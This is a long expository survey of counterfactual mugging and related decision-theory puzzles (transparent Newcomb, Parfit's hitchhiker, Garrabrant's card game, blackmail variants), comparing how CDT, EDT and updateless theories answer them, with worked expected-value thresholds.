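# Variants of counterfactual mugging: the card game, blackmail, simulation and transparent Newcomb

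## Counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory that asks whether you should hand over money after losing a coin toss, when the only reason to pay is that a reliable predictor would have rewarded your willingness to pay if you had won. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a forum post, gave the problem its usual form, though a comment on the post points to an earlier version by Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. Other writers have since rebuilt the problem as a card game, changed it to resemble blackmail, and asked whether the person facing the demand might be a simulation run by the predictor. These variants are easier to understand alongside two older puzzles, transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent also has to give something up after the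 predictor has acted.

### Paying after a lost toss

The predictor in these problems is usually called Omega. It never lies, and it can predict what you would do even in situations you never face. In Nesov's problem, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 after tails. You learn about the game only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

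Counterfactual mugging rules out two simple reasons to pay. The deal never comes up again, so paying can't improve your reputation with Omega. The coin is also deterministic, so it lands tails in nearly all the parallel worlds of many-worlds quantum mechanics, and few if any copies of you get the reward.

Before the toss there are two branches, that is, two ways the chance event could turn out. A policy is a rule that says what you do for each thing you might observe, and its ex ante value is its expected value calculated before you observe anything. For the policy of paying if asked, the sum is

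½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

The policy of refusing is worth $0, because Omega predicts the refusal and keeps the $10,000. Once you know that the coin landed tails, though, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is over which one you should act on.

An agent that reasons in the ordinary way calculates expected value after the observation, using only the possibilities that the observation hasn't ruled out. Seeing tails rules out heads, the only branch where a willingness to pay earned anything. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that is best by the probabilities it held before the observation, and then follows it. It knows that the coin landed tails but doesn't reconsider its policy because of that.

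An updating agent can be made to pay by arranging things beforehand. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. On tails you would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so anybody would pay. Binding yourself to an action before the situation arises is called precommitment. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the problem, has a reference page on it that reports general agreement that anyone who can precommit should do so. People disagree about whether an agent who never had the chance to precommit, like the one in Nesov's story, should pay.

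One popular argument for paying comes from the comments under the original post. Suppose Omega told you that it would have given you $10,000, but it had simulated your response to the request for $100 and found that you refused. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. According to the argument, both scenarios are equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when asked. Another commenter replied that the scenarios are no longer equally likely, since the coin has landed. That reply seems right as far as it goes. The argument establishes what you should want before the toss, which nobody denies, but it needs a further premise to show that you should still want it afterward, when the reason for wanting it is gone.

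A more everyday version in the same comments tries to supply the premise. Your friend Bob, acting for you while you are out, buys one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket costs $100 and loses. Bob asks for his $100 back, and most people feel they owe it to him. But you also have a friendship with Bob to protect. And the mugging depends on the prize going only to someone who would pay after losing, while it is unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who would refuse him the $100. So the feeling of owing Bob may have little bearing on whether to pay Omega.

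### What CDT, EDT and UDT advise

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Paying cannot change how the coin landed and only loses the agent $100, so a CDT agent refuses. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given what it already knows. An EDT agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would only be news that it had lost $100, and it also refuses.

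Both agents would have signed the contract before the toss. CDT recommends signing because it would cause Omega to predict payment, and EDT recommends it because it would be excellent news about the heads branch. Each theory therefore recommends committing in advance not to do what it later recommends.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the highest ex ante value, counting every place where its algorithm's output matters. In the mugging, these are the agent's answer on tails and Omega's forecast of that answer on heads. The expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, so the agent pays with or without a contract.

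Nesov's post ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as "winning", which many on the forum took to be the point of rationality. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, one can read the demand to win as a reason to keep the money, because the agent knows that the heads branch did not happen. The same page says the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that most people switch to paying if they imagine that Omega makes such offers all the time. But they may switch because they imagine future rounds, which the original problem does not have.

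### Two open boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, Box A visibly holds $1,000 and Box B is opaque. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in Box B if it expects you to take only Box B, and nothing if it expects you to take both. CDT agents take both boxes because their choice can no longer causally affect the contents. EDT agents take only Box B because doing so is good evidence that the million is inside.

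In transparent Newcomb, Box B is see-through, so you see the million before you choose. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit this version to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, but the idea is much older. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds it in the work of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) is part of the founding literature of CDT. In the passage Greene quotes from a 1981 printing, the subject takes the opaque box first, learns what is in it, and then decides whether to take the thousand.

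Making Box B transparent forces a change in Omega's rule. In the original problem, Omega could forecast whether you would take one box. Now your choice may depend on what you see, which in turn depends on the forecast. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* shows that the original rule fails for an agent who takes both boxes on seeing Box B full and only Box B on seeing it empty. Omega's forecast about this agent will be wrong whether it fills the box or leaves it empty. An agent who does the opposite, taking only Box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, is a milder problem, because either forecast would come true and the rule doesn't say which to make. Omega therefore has to predict what you would do on seeing a full box, which has a definite answer for all four policies.

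| Choice if B is full | Choice if B is empty | Old rule: fill B if the agent will take only B | New rule: fill B if the agent would take only B on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Only B | Fill | Fill |
| Only B | Both | Either forecast comes true | Fill |
| Both | Only B | No forecast comes true | Leave empty |
| Both | Both | Leave empty | Leave empty |

Arbital's entry also gives Omega a small chance of error. If Omega were infallible, an agent who sees a full box and considers taking both boxes would be considering something impossible, which is a separate problem.

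A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is there and taking it does no harm. An EDT agent, which takes one box in the original problem, now takes both as well. Leaving the $1,000 was attractive only as evidence that the unseen box held the million, and an agent that can see the million doesn't need that evidence. Omega foresees this, so the agent nearly always finds Box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would therefore pay to be blindfolded before looking, since it would then be back in the original problem and would predictably take one box. A UDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because the policy of taking only Box B on seeing it full has the highest ex ante value, and the agent follows that policy even when it can see the $1,000.

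David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, answered the charge that two-boxing makes people poor. He argued that, in the original problem, two-boxers never have a choice between taking the million and leaving it, and would be a thousand dollars poorer if they took only one box. If anything, this reply sounds more convincing when the boxes are transparent. According to Greene, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who leave the thousand in the transparent case "insane".

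Greene thinks the two camps disagree because they have different experiments in mind. One experiment holds the contents of the boxes fixed and varies the act, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The other varies the decision theory and lets the predictor respond to it, so agents whose theory says to take one box tend to get the million. Both results are correct, which is probably why repeating them has not ended the argument.

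### The ride out of the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, told a milder story than the one that now carries his name. Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and a stranger, the only other driver around, stops. Parfit promises a great reward on reaching home. But he is "transparent, unable to deceive others", since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying at the end of the ride would be worse for him. He knows he won't pay, the driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. (Transparency here belongs to the person, as Greene warns; it has nothing to do with boxes.)

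Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get him home. A person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do, and a man who knows that he never acts against his own interest knows that he will break this promise. Parfit concludes that, under a theory of pure self-interest, such a person should become trustworthy if he can, but the later payment is still irrational. This view predates counterfactual mugging by twenty-five years and is very close to where the debate about that problem stands.

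In a later version, the traveller is dying of thirst, both parties are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* takes this version from a post called *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. Yudkowsky and Soares added the numbers that most discussions now use. The fee is $1,000, payable from a cash machine in the city, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

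Once in the city, a CDT agent would see that paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, and an EDT agent would see that paying gives no further evidence that it is safe. Both would refuse to pay and know this while still in the desert, so the driver leaves them there. A UDT agent pays. According to Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the agent works out that the best policy is to pay on seeing the city, and arriving there does not change that computation.

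Here the driver corresponds to Omega, the ride to the million, and the fee to the thousand left in Box A. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems "precisely equivalent", and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a single model for both. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because dying in a desert is vivid, and cheating a rescuer feels like betrayal in a way that outguessing a predictor does not. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the hitchhiker as an argument for the updateless answer, because people may want to pay partly out of gratitude.

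### How accurate the predictor has to be

None of these problems requires a perfect predictor. Let s be the predictor's accuracy, and assume it is the same for agents who would pay and agents who would not. Death in the desert counts as $0 and rescue as $1,000,000. In transparent Newcomb, "paying" means leaving the $1,000 in Box A when Box B is full, and we assume that everyone who finds Box B empty takes the $1,000.

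| Problem | Ex ante value of paying | Ex ante value of refusing | Paying is better when s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | $5,000s − $50 | $5,000(1 − s) | 50.5% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $999,000s | $1,000,000(1 − s) | about 50.03% |
| Transparent Newcomb | $999,000s + $1,000 | $1,000,000(1 − s) + $1,000 | about 50.03% |

The rows for the hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb differ by $1,000, which every agent in transparent Newcomb gets whatever its policy. Adding the same amount to every payoff cannot affect a choice, so the thresholds are equal, and the claim that the two problems share a structure is exactly right at these stakes.

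The mugging's smaller sums only partly explain its higher threshold. With stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold would be 50.05%, still about twice as far above 50% as the hitchhiker's. The remaining difference comes from the structure of the problem. Someone willing to pay in the mugging loses the money whenever the coin lands tails, whatever Omega predicted, while a willing hitchhiker owes the fee only after the driver has correctly predicted that he will pay and taken him to town.

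All the thresholds are very low in practice. Being ready to pay is worthwhile even if the driver is only slightly better than chance at reading faces. But these values are ex ante, so they give no reason to reject the view that a person already in the city should update on being there.

### Who gets the benefit

With a perfect predictor, agents who would give up the $1,000 do better in both Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb. The hitchhiker who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, while one who would refuse dies in the desert. In transparent Newcomb, an agent who would leave the $1,000 behind gets $1 million, while one who would take both boxes never sees a full box. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who would refuse still gets to choose when the coin lands tails, and keeps the $100 that a payer would lose. Greene's second experiment, which varies the decision theory, therefore has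 a different result in the mugging. On tails, switching to a theory that pays makes the agent poorer, and the improvement appears only in the average over heads and tails.

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes this difference as one between all-upside and mixed-upside cases. Updateless choice benefits the agent who is choosing in all-upside cases, but in mixed-upside cases it benefits a possible self in another branch that the agent no longer believes in. Demski's all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a relative of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction itself. LessWrong classifies Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside and the mugging as mixed-upside.

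Demski argues that the case for paying in counterfactual mugging depends entirely on the agent's prior, the probabilities it held at the start. If the prior probability of heads is p, paying has an ex ante value of $10,000p − $100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1/101, or roughly 1%. An agent whose prior for heads was lower should refuse even by updateless standards. Parfit's hitchhiker has no such threshold when the driver predicts perfectly.

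The first commenter on Demski's post objects that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case. The commenter says the cases differ in whether the self who is choosing exists regardless of the choice. It does in the mugging, but in Agent Simulates Predictor, a different choice would mean that the agent's situation never came about. Demski accepted the point and restated the distinction in terms of commitments: a commitment in an all-upside case rules out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while one in a mixed-upside case takes an uncertain gamble.

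The restatement is better, but it depends on the predictor being perfect. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred people who would refuse to pay gets the ride anyway and keeps the $1,000. Once in the city, that person would only lose money by paying, just like anyone facing Omega on tails. An agent who updates fully on its surroundings has the same reason to refuse in both cases, so it is hard to see what principle could lead it to pay the driver but refuse Omega.

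Demski notes that one can build a decision theory that handles all-upside cases well but does not help with mixed-upside ones. Timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, may be one. An agent following it considers what would happen if its algorithm had a different output. According to Arbital, this agent pays the driver even without any updateless feature, because if its algorithm refused, it would have died in the desert. LessWrong describes the theory's answer to the mugging as undefined.

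A comment on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents whose uncertainty is too deep for a single probability distribution, divides the problems differently. It separates them by whether you have a decent chance of reaching the situation the prediction was about, and so of proving it wrong, when the predictor has misjudged you. You have that chance in counterfactual mugging, because even if Omega wrongly predicts that you would refuse, the coin still lands tails half the time, and then Omega asks and you pay. You don't have it in transparent Newcomb or Parfit's hitchhiker. If Omega wrongly expects you to take both boxes, it leaves Box B empty, so you never face the full box that you would have taken alone. If the driver wrongly expects you not to pay, you die in the desert before you have the chance to pay.

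The comment uses the test to identify problems that can be rewritten, with little distortion, as ordinary problems in which an agent acts and its environment responds, which makes practical algorithms easier to find. Transparent Newcomb and the hitchhiker are still well-defined problems, but rewriting them this way can distort them badly. The test also differs from Demski's distinction. The original Newcomb's problem is all-upside, but it passes the test because an agent still faces the boxes and chooses even when Omega has misjudged it.

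## Versions that change the predictor, the payoffs or the coin

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned counterfactual mugging into a card game without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, retells the game with players called Alice and Bob.

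### A card game without Omega

Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it is low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. They play once and make no deals. Bob is in another room and can't read Alice's face, but he is very good at working out how she thinks.

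Bob's losses follow what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which makes honesty his best choice. Suppose he believes that the card is high with probability x. His expected loss from announcing p is

x(1 − p)² + (1 − x)p² = (p − x)² + x(1 − x)

He can't do anything about the second term, and the first is zero only when p = x.

Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it, and Bob knows she would hide either card, he says ½ and she loses 25 cents. A player who updates on seeing the low card will therefore always show it. But Bob can work this out, so when such a player hides a high card, he concludes that it is high and says 1, and she loses a dollar.

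| Alice's policy | Loss on a low card | Loss on a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help. Say Alice shows a low card with probability q. Bob then meets silence whenever the card is high, which has probability ½, and whenever it is low and she hides it, which has probability (1 − q)/2. After silence, his honest estimate is

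p = ½ ÷ [½ + (1 − q)/2] = 1/(2 − q)

Silence has a total probability of (2 − q)/2, so Alice's average loss is

(2 − q)/2 × 1/(2 − q)² = 1/[2(2 − q)]

This rises from 25 cents when q is 0 to 50 cents when q is 1, so any showing at all hurts her.

The reason is that Alice's average loss is the average of p², which equals the square of p's average plus the variance of p. Half the cards are high and Bob is honest, so his estimates average ½ whatever Alice does, and the first term is always ¼. Anything Alice reveals increases the variance, and her average loss rises by the same amount. If she lost p dollars instead of p², she would lose 50 cents on average under every policy, and before the deal she would have no reason to care about secrecy.

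### Disclosure and commitment in economics

Economists had already studied both rows of the table. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed sellers who can either prove how good their product is or stay silent. Buyers are suspicious of silence, so the seller with the best product discloses. The second-best seller is then the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. It requires that proof cost nothing and that buyers know the seller has the information, and both conditions hold in Garrabrant's game. With only two cards, unraveling takes one step. If Alice and Bob each do what is best given what they have seen, she shows every low card and loses 50 cents on average.

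In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow let the sender of information commit, before learning the facts, to a rule for what the receiver will see. They plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. Where the curve is concave, as −p² is, the sender does best by revealing nothing. If Alice could commit in this way, she would never show a card and would lose only 25 cents.

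So being able to commit is worth 25 cents a game to Alice. Demski and Garrabrant note that she would want to commit visibly, before the deal, to keeping her card hidden. An agent following UDT "can keep secrets" without making such a commitment, but it saves the 25 cents only if Bob can tell that it is this kind of agent. Bob has to infer Alice's rule from what he knows about her, whereas the receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows the sender's rule.

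### How well the game matches the mugging

A low card corresponds to tails, and hiding it corresponds to paying Omega. Alice gives up 25 cents when the card is low in order to save 75 cents when it is high. Demski and Garrabrant call the two problems equivalent.

The match is less exact if the odds change. Let h be the probability of a high card, and suppose both players know it. If Alice never shows her card, she loses h² dollars every time, while if she shows low cards, she loses a dollar with probability h. Since h² is smaller than h whenever h is strictly between 0 and 1, never showing is always better ex ante. Paying Omega, by contrast, is worthwhile only if heads had a prior probability above 1/101. The difference arises because Bob assigns a lower probability to a hidden card being high as high cards become rarer, so hiding a low card costs Alice less, whereas Omega charges $100 whatever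 the odds.

Garrabrant prefers the card game because nobody in it is trying to trick anyone. Someone facing Omega may suspect a trick and reject the scenario. In the card game, Bob only reports what he believes, and Alice creates the dilemma herself by wanting to be able to keep a secret. Removing the suspicion of a trick is an improvement because it takes away an easy excuse for not answering the question.

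But Bob has to be a much better predictor than Omega for secrecy to be the better policy. Suppose he identifies Alice's policy correctly with probability s and treats his reading as certain. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents when he is right and a dollar when he is wrong, for an average of 1 − 0.75s dollars. If she shows low cards, she loses money only on high ones, and her average loss is 0.125 + 0.375s dollars. Secrecy is better only when s is above 7/9, or about 78%, compared with 50.5% in the mugging. The threshold is higher partly because the stakes are less lopsided, and partly because a secretive player whom Bob misreads loses a dollar even on a low card. An ordinary human opponent in another room may not be good enough.

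Garrabrant's card game is less like poker than it seems. People who like the game often call it realistic, because good poker players also have to think about the hands they might have held. But in a standard poker equilibrium, a player who bluffs with a weak hand expects to do at least as well as she would by folding, so a player who updates on her hand can bluff too. In Garrabrant's game, once Alice has seen that her card is low, hiding it simply lowers her payoff.

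Garrabrant draws a better everyday comparison, with refusing to confirm or deny something. People on the forum call this Glomarizing, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine and then would neither confirm nor deny knowing about. If people with nothing to hide always answered, refusing would reveal that someone had a secret. So anyone who wants to be able to keep a secret later has to refuse now, even when the honest answer would be harmless.

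One commenter on the game said they would show the low card if the game were truly unique, for instance if someone erased Bob's memory afterward. In real life, the commenter argued, hiding the card makes sense because it affects how Bob and people close to him will think about you in later games. Repetition does give even an updating player a reason to hide the card. However, Garrabrant's version already rules out later games, and the 75 cents comes from Bob's view of Alice in this one. The commenter is giving the updating answer, that the card is already low and hiding it only loses money, and the game adds no new argument against that answer.

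### When Omega asks on heads as well

The forum writer Chris Leong and a user called cousin_it independently came up with the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma in 2019, hoping it would supply the missing argument. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 either way. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result.

| Your policy | You receive on heads | You receive on tails |
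|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the two players are you if the coin lands heads and you if it lands tails. Whatever you would do on the other result, refusing leaves you $100 richer, but refusing on both leaves you with nothing.

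In this version, unlike the original mugging, paying on both results leaves you better off however the coin lands, so it is an all-upside problem in Demski's terms. Cousin_it argued that agents who care about the other branch get $9,900 for certain, while agents who don't get nothing for certain, and could not think of a problem where the reverse happens. Leong used the example to challenge the main reason for refusing Omega, the principle that you should consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. Under that principle, once you have seen heads, what you would have done on tails seems irrelevant, so you refuse. Leong concluded that we should evaluate whole policies instead of single acts.

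A commenter replied that you can pay here for selfish reasons, without caring about any other branch. If you know that you would act the same way on heads and on tails, then paying now means that you would also have paid on the other result, so Omega gives you $10,000 in the world you are in. An EDT agent that expects its two responses to match will pay for this reason but refuse in Nesov's original mugging, and these choices are consistent.

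Leong came to accept the objection and suggested making the demands unequal, with Omega asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. An agent that knows it reasons consistently could then no longer assume that it would give the same answer to both. This doesn't seem to help much, because both demands are tiny next to $10,000 and it is hard to imagine reasoning that would lead someone to pay $100 but refuse $200. The dilemma does count against anyone who ignores the other branch even as a guide to what Omega has predicted, but not against the view that you should ignore the other branch once nothing in this one depends on it.

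### A predictor who rewards refusal

A commenter on Nesov's original post invented No-mega, an opposite of Omega. No-mega predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. It doesn't ask you for anything or give you a choice.

Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise. The expected value of a policy of paying Omega is $4,950(1 − r), and that of refusing is $10,000r. Paying is better only when r is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33%. An updateless agent that thinks the two predictors equally likely should therefore refuse to pay, even when it meets Omega.

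In the forum thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one reply was that a UDT agent pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Another was that a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, so whoever poses it may stipulate that no anti-mugger exists. The person who started the thread was not satisfied, and asked why an agent that updates on having met Omega shouldn't also update on the coin. If the agent updates on neither, they added, only its beliefs from before it had heard of any such predictor matter.

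Stipulating that No-mega doesn't exist answers that question only for the thought experiment. A more substantial reply, from another discussion, is that a reasonable prior gives less weight to worlds that take longer to describe. No-mega has to reason about how you would behave toward Omega, so a world containing it needs a longer description than one containing Omega alone. This may be enough to keep r below a third, but the case for paying then depends on how your prior measures complexity.

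### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov also proposed a version with no chance event. Omega looks up the 10,000th digit of pi and treats an even digit as tails and an odd one as heads. Before you learn the digit, even and odd seem equally likely to you, just as heads and tails do. But the digit could not have been different, whereas we ordinarily say that a coin could have landed the other way.

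The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a harder case suggested by Wei Dai. Omega uses the millionth digit. By the time it asks for the money, you have enough computing power to work out the digit yourself, so it might as well be asking you to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

The post gives an argument for paying anyway, in which an agent that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The program can calculate the digit, and the agent will receive whatever the program wins. Deciding whether the program should pay amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that gives each possibility a 50% chance will take the bet, so its program will pay Omega despite having a proof that the digit is even. If the agent should always do what it would have programmed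 a successor to do, it should pay as well.

Commenters doubted that the problem makes sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what you would do after correctly finding it to be even, but you can't correctly find an odd digit to be even. Omega could instead predict how you would respond to a message that the digit is even. That question has a definite answer, but it differs from the original one if you would check the message yourself.

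*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a rule for deciding what to update on. Suppose Omega will ask for $1 if a hidden bit is 0, and will give you $2 if it is 1 and you would have paid on 0. You can first look at a second bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. If you always pay, your ex ante value is 50 cents. If you look, and are willing to pay only when the second bit is 1, it is

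½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents

Looking at the second bit helps only if Omega keeps that bit at its actual value when it imagines the hidden bit being different. If Omega would change both bits together, you should choose your policy before looking. The rule is to update on everything the predictor holds fixed and to be updateless about the rest. For a digit of pi, the answer then depends on how much of mathematics Omega alters when it imagines a different digit. The post argues that there is no clean way to alter one digit, because so many other calculations depend on it.

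Some forum writers favor a simpler compromise: update on the results of your own calculations but not on what you observe. An agent that does this pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when the agent has worked out the digit. It never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. In the successor argument, though, it would still write a program that pays, so it has the same conflict between commitment and later choice as CDT and EDT.

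### Paying every week for one toss

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, also challenges the original coin-toss case by having Omega repeat its request. Omega asks for $100 after tails, and you pay. A week later it returns and asks again, based on the same toss. In the third week it explains that it will keep coming forever. If the coin had landed heads, it would have brought you $10,000 in every week that it predicted you would pay after tails.

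An agent following UDT pays every week forever. The choice between always paying and always refusing has the same structure as a single mugging, with the possible gain and loss both multiplied by the number of visits. Demski suspects that many readers who would willingly pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week, having paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Their doubts may grow if Omega uses the same digit of pi every week instead of a coin.

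Paying at first and stopping later is hard to justify. You knew from the first visit that the coin had landed tails, and nothing you learn afterward makes that more certain. If paying is foolish in the hundredth week, it was probably foolish in the first, and the story only makes the cost easier to feel. A defender of paying can reply that the story also makes the benefit easier to feel, since the imagined winnings on heads would have reached $1 million by then.

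An agent might abandon its earlier judgment because it has thought of something new. Demski and Garrabrant warn that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation, which no realistic agent can do. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, and then judge its commitments again by the revised prior. The agent could then reconsider a promise to pay Omega if it had never imagined an anti-mugger. This wouldn't end the weekly payments, because after the third visit there is nothing new to think of. To stop paying, the agent would need another reason to give up its original odds.

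## Demands that depend on the prediction: extremely counterfactual mugging and blackmail

In the original mugging, a coin flip determines whether Omega asks for money. In 2011 a forum user called Bongo proposed extremely counterfactual mugging, in which Omega's prediction determines this instead. Omega gives you $1,000 if it predicts that you would pay $100 when asked. If it predicts that you would refuse, it asks you for the $100. Omega has now asked you, and you must decide whether to pay.

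Blackmail reverses this rule, since a blackmailer who can predict your response threatens you only if you would give in. An updateless agent pays Omega and refuses the blackmailer, in both cases because that policy makes the demand unlikely to arrive. CDT and EDT agents take the demand as given, so they refuse Omega and pay the blackmailer.

### Asking only those who would refuse

If Omega is infallible, someone who would pay always gets the $1,000 and never hears the demand, while someone who would refuse always hears it and gets nothing. Being willing to pay costs nothing, so the problem is all-upside in Demski's terms.

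Several readers replied that an infallible Omega leaves you nothing to decide. It asks only people who will refuse, so if it has asked you, you will refuse. One of them added that anyone who decided to pay should expect to fail, since counterfeit bills or a windstorm carrying the money off would be less surprising than a mistake by Omega. Others answered that these problems need only a good predictor. A small chance of error makes the situation possible, though anyone who pays proves that Omega misjudged them.

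If Omega's accuracy is s, someone who would pay gets on average

$1,000s − $100(1 − s)

and someone who would refuse gets $1,000(1 − s). Paying is the better policy when s is above 11/21, or about 52.4%. One commenter used the same formula for payers but assumed that refusers get nothing, which would put the threshold at only 1/11, or about 9%. But an Omega that makes mistakes also rewards some refusers. At 30% accuracy, payers average $230 and refusers $700.

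Another forum user preferred this problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, saying it has the same structure without the distraction of trust and promises. It does remove the distraction, but the structure is a little different. The hitchhiker pays a driver who judged him correctly and saved his life. This problem is a harder test of the updateless answer because anyone who pays Omega has just missed $1,000 through Omega's mistake and has nothing to be grateful for.

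### A threat aimed at those who would pay

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmail case called Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher known for honesty obtains its source code and can predict from it exactly what the AI will do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only after becoming quite sure that the AI will pay.

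If the AI follows CDT, it pays once the virus is out, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million. The researcher can tell this from the code, and so releases the virus. An EDT agent also pays, because it too already knows that the virus is out. An AI that would refuse never receives the threat and loses nothing.

A CDT agent that had to build a trading AI before the researcher got the code would still build one that refuses, because at that stage the design affects the prediction and therefore whether the researcher releases the virus. After the release, a refusal can only cause the crash. CDT has the same conflict over the contract in counterfactual mugging.

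Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose policies instead of single acts. They argue that an agent that chooses policies can always pick the one an updating agent would follow, while an updating agent cannot always follow the best policy. This argument shows only that choosing policies never does worse than updating when judged before any observation.

Refusing is the better policy if the researcher predicts the AI's response with accuracy s above 60%. An AI that would pay faces the threat with probability s and loses an average of s × $100 million. An AI that would refuse faces it with probability 1 − s and loses an average of (1 − s) × $150 million. Even a risk-neutral researcher should want to be more than 60% sure of payment before releasing the virus, because doing so gains $100 million if the AI pays and loses $150 million if it refuses.

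| | Extremely counterfactual mugging | Counterfactual Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the demand | Predicted refusers | Predicted payers |
| Loss from paying, once asked | $100 | $100 million |
| Loss from refusing, once asked | Nothing | $150 million |
| CDT and EDT agents | Refuse | Pay |
| Updateless agents | Pay | Refuse |
| Accuracy above which the updateless policy is better | 52.4% | 60% |

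Some blackmailers might threaten everyone without predicting anything. If a fraction u of them do this and the rest predict perfectly, an AI that would pay always faces a threat and loses $100 million, while one that would refuse loses $150u million on average. Refusing is better only when u is below two-thirds, so an updateless agent doesn't refuse in every case. It should pay if it thinks more than two-thirds of blackmailers would have threatened it anyway.

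### When the blackmailer has an old copy

A CDT agent that expects blackmail can protect itself by rewriting its own code so that it will refuse. This protection fails in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem. The researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI knows this and can modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, but the researcher has to predict from the original code whether and how it will do so.

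An AI whose original code would lead it to commit to refusing is safe, because the researcher can predict this and will leave it alone. But a CDT agent won't make the commitment. It reasons that the prediction depends on the old copy of its code, which it can no longer affect. If that copy would commit to refusing, no threat will come whatever the AI does. Otherwise the threat will come, and the AI will be $50 million better off if it is still free to pay. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an AI certain that the copy would not commit would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the commitment for it.

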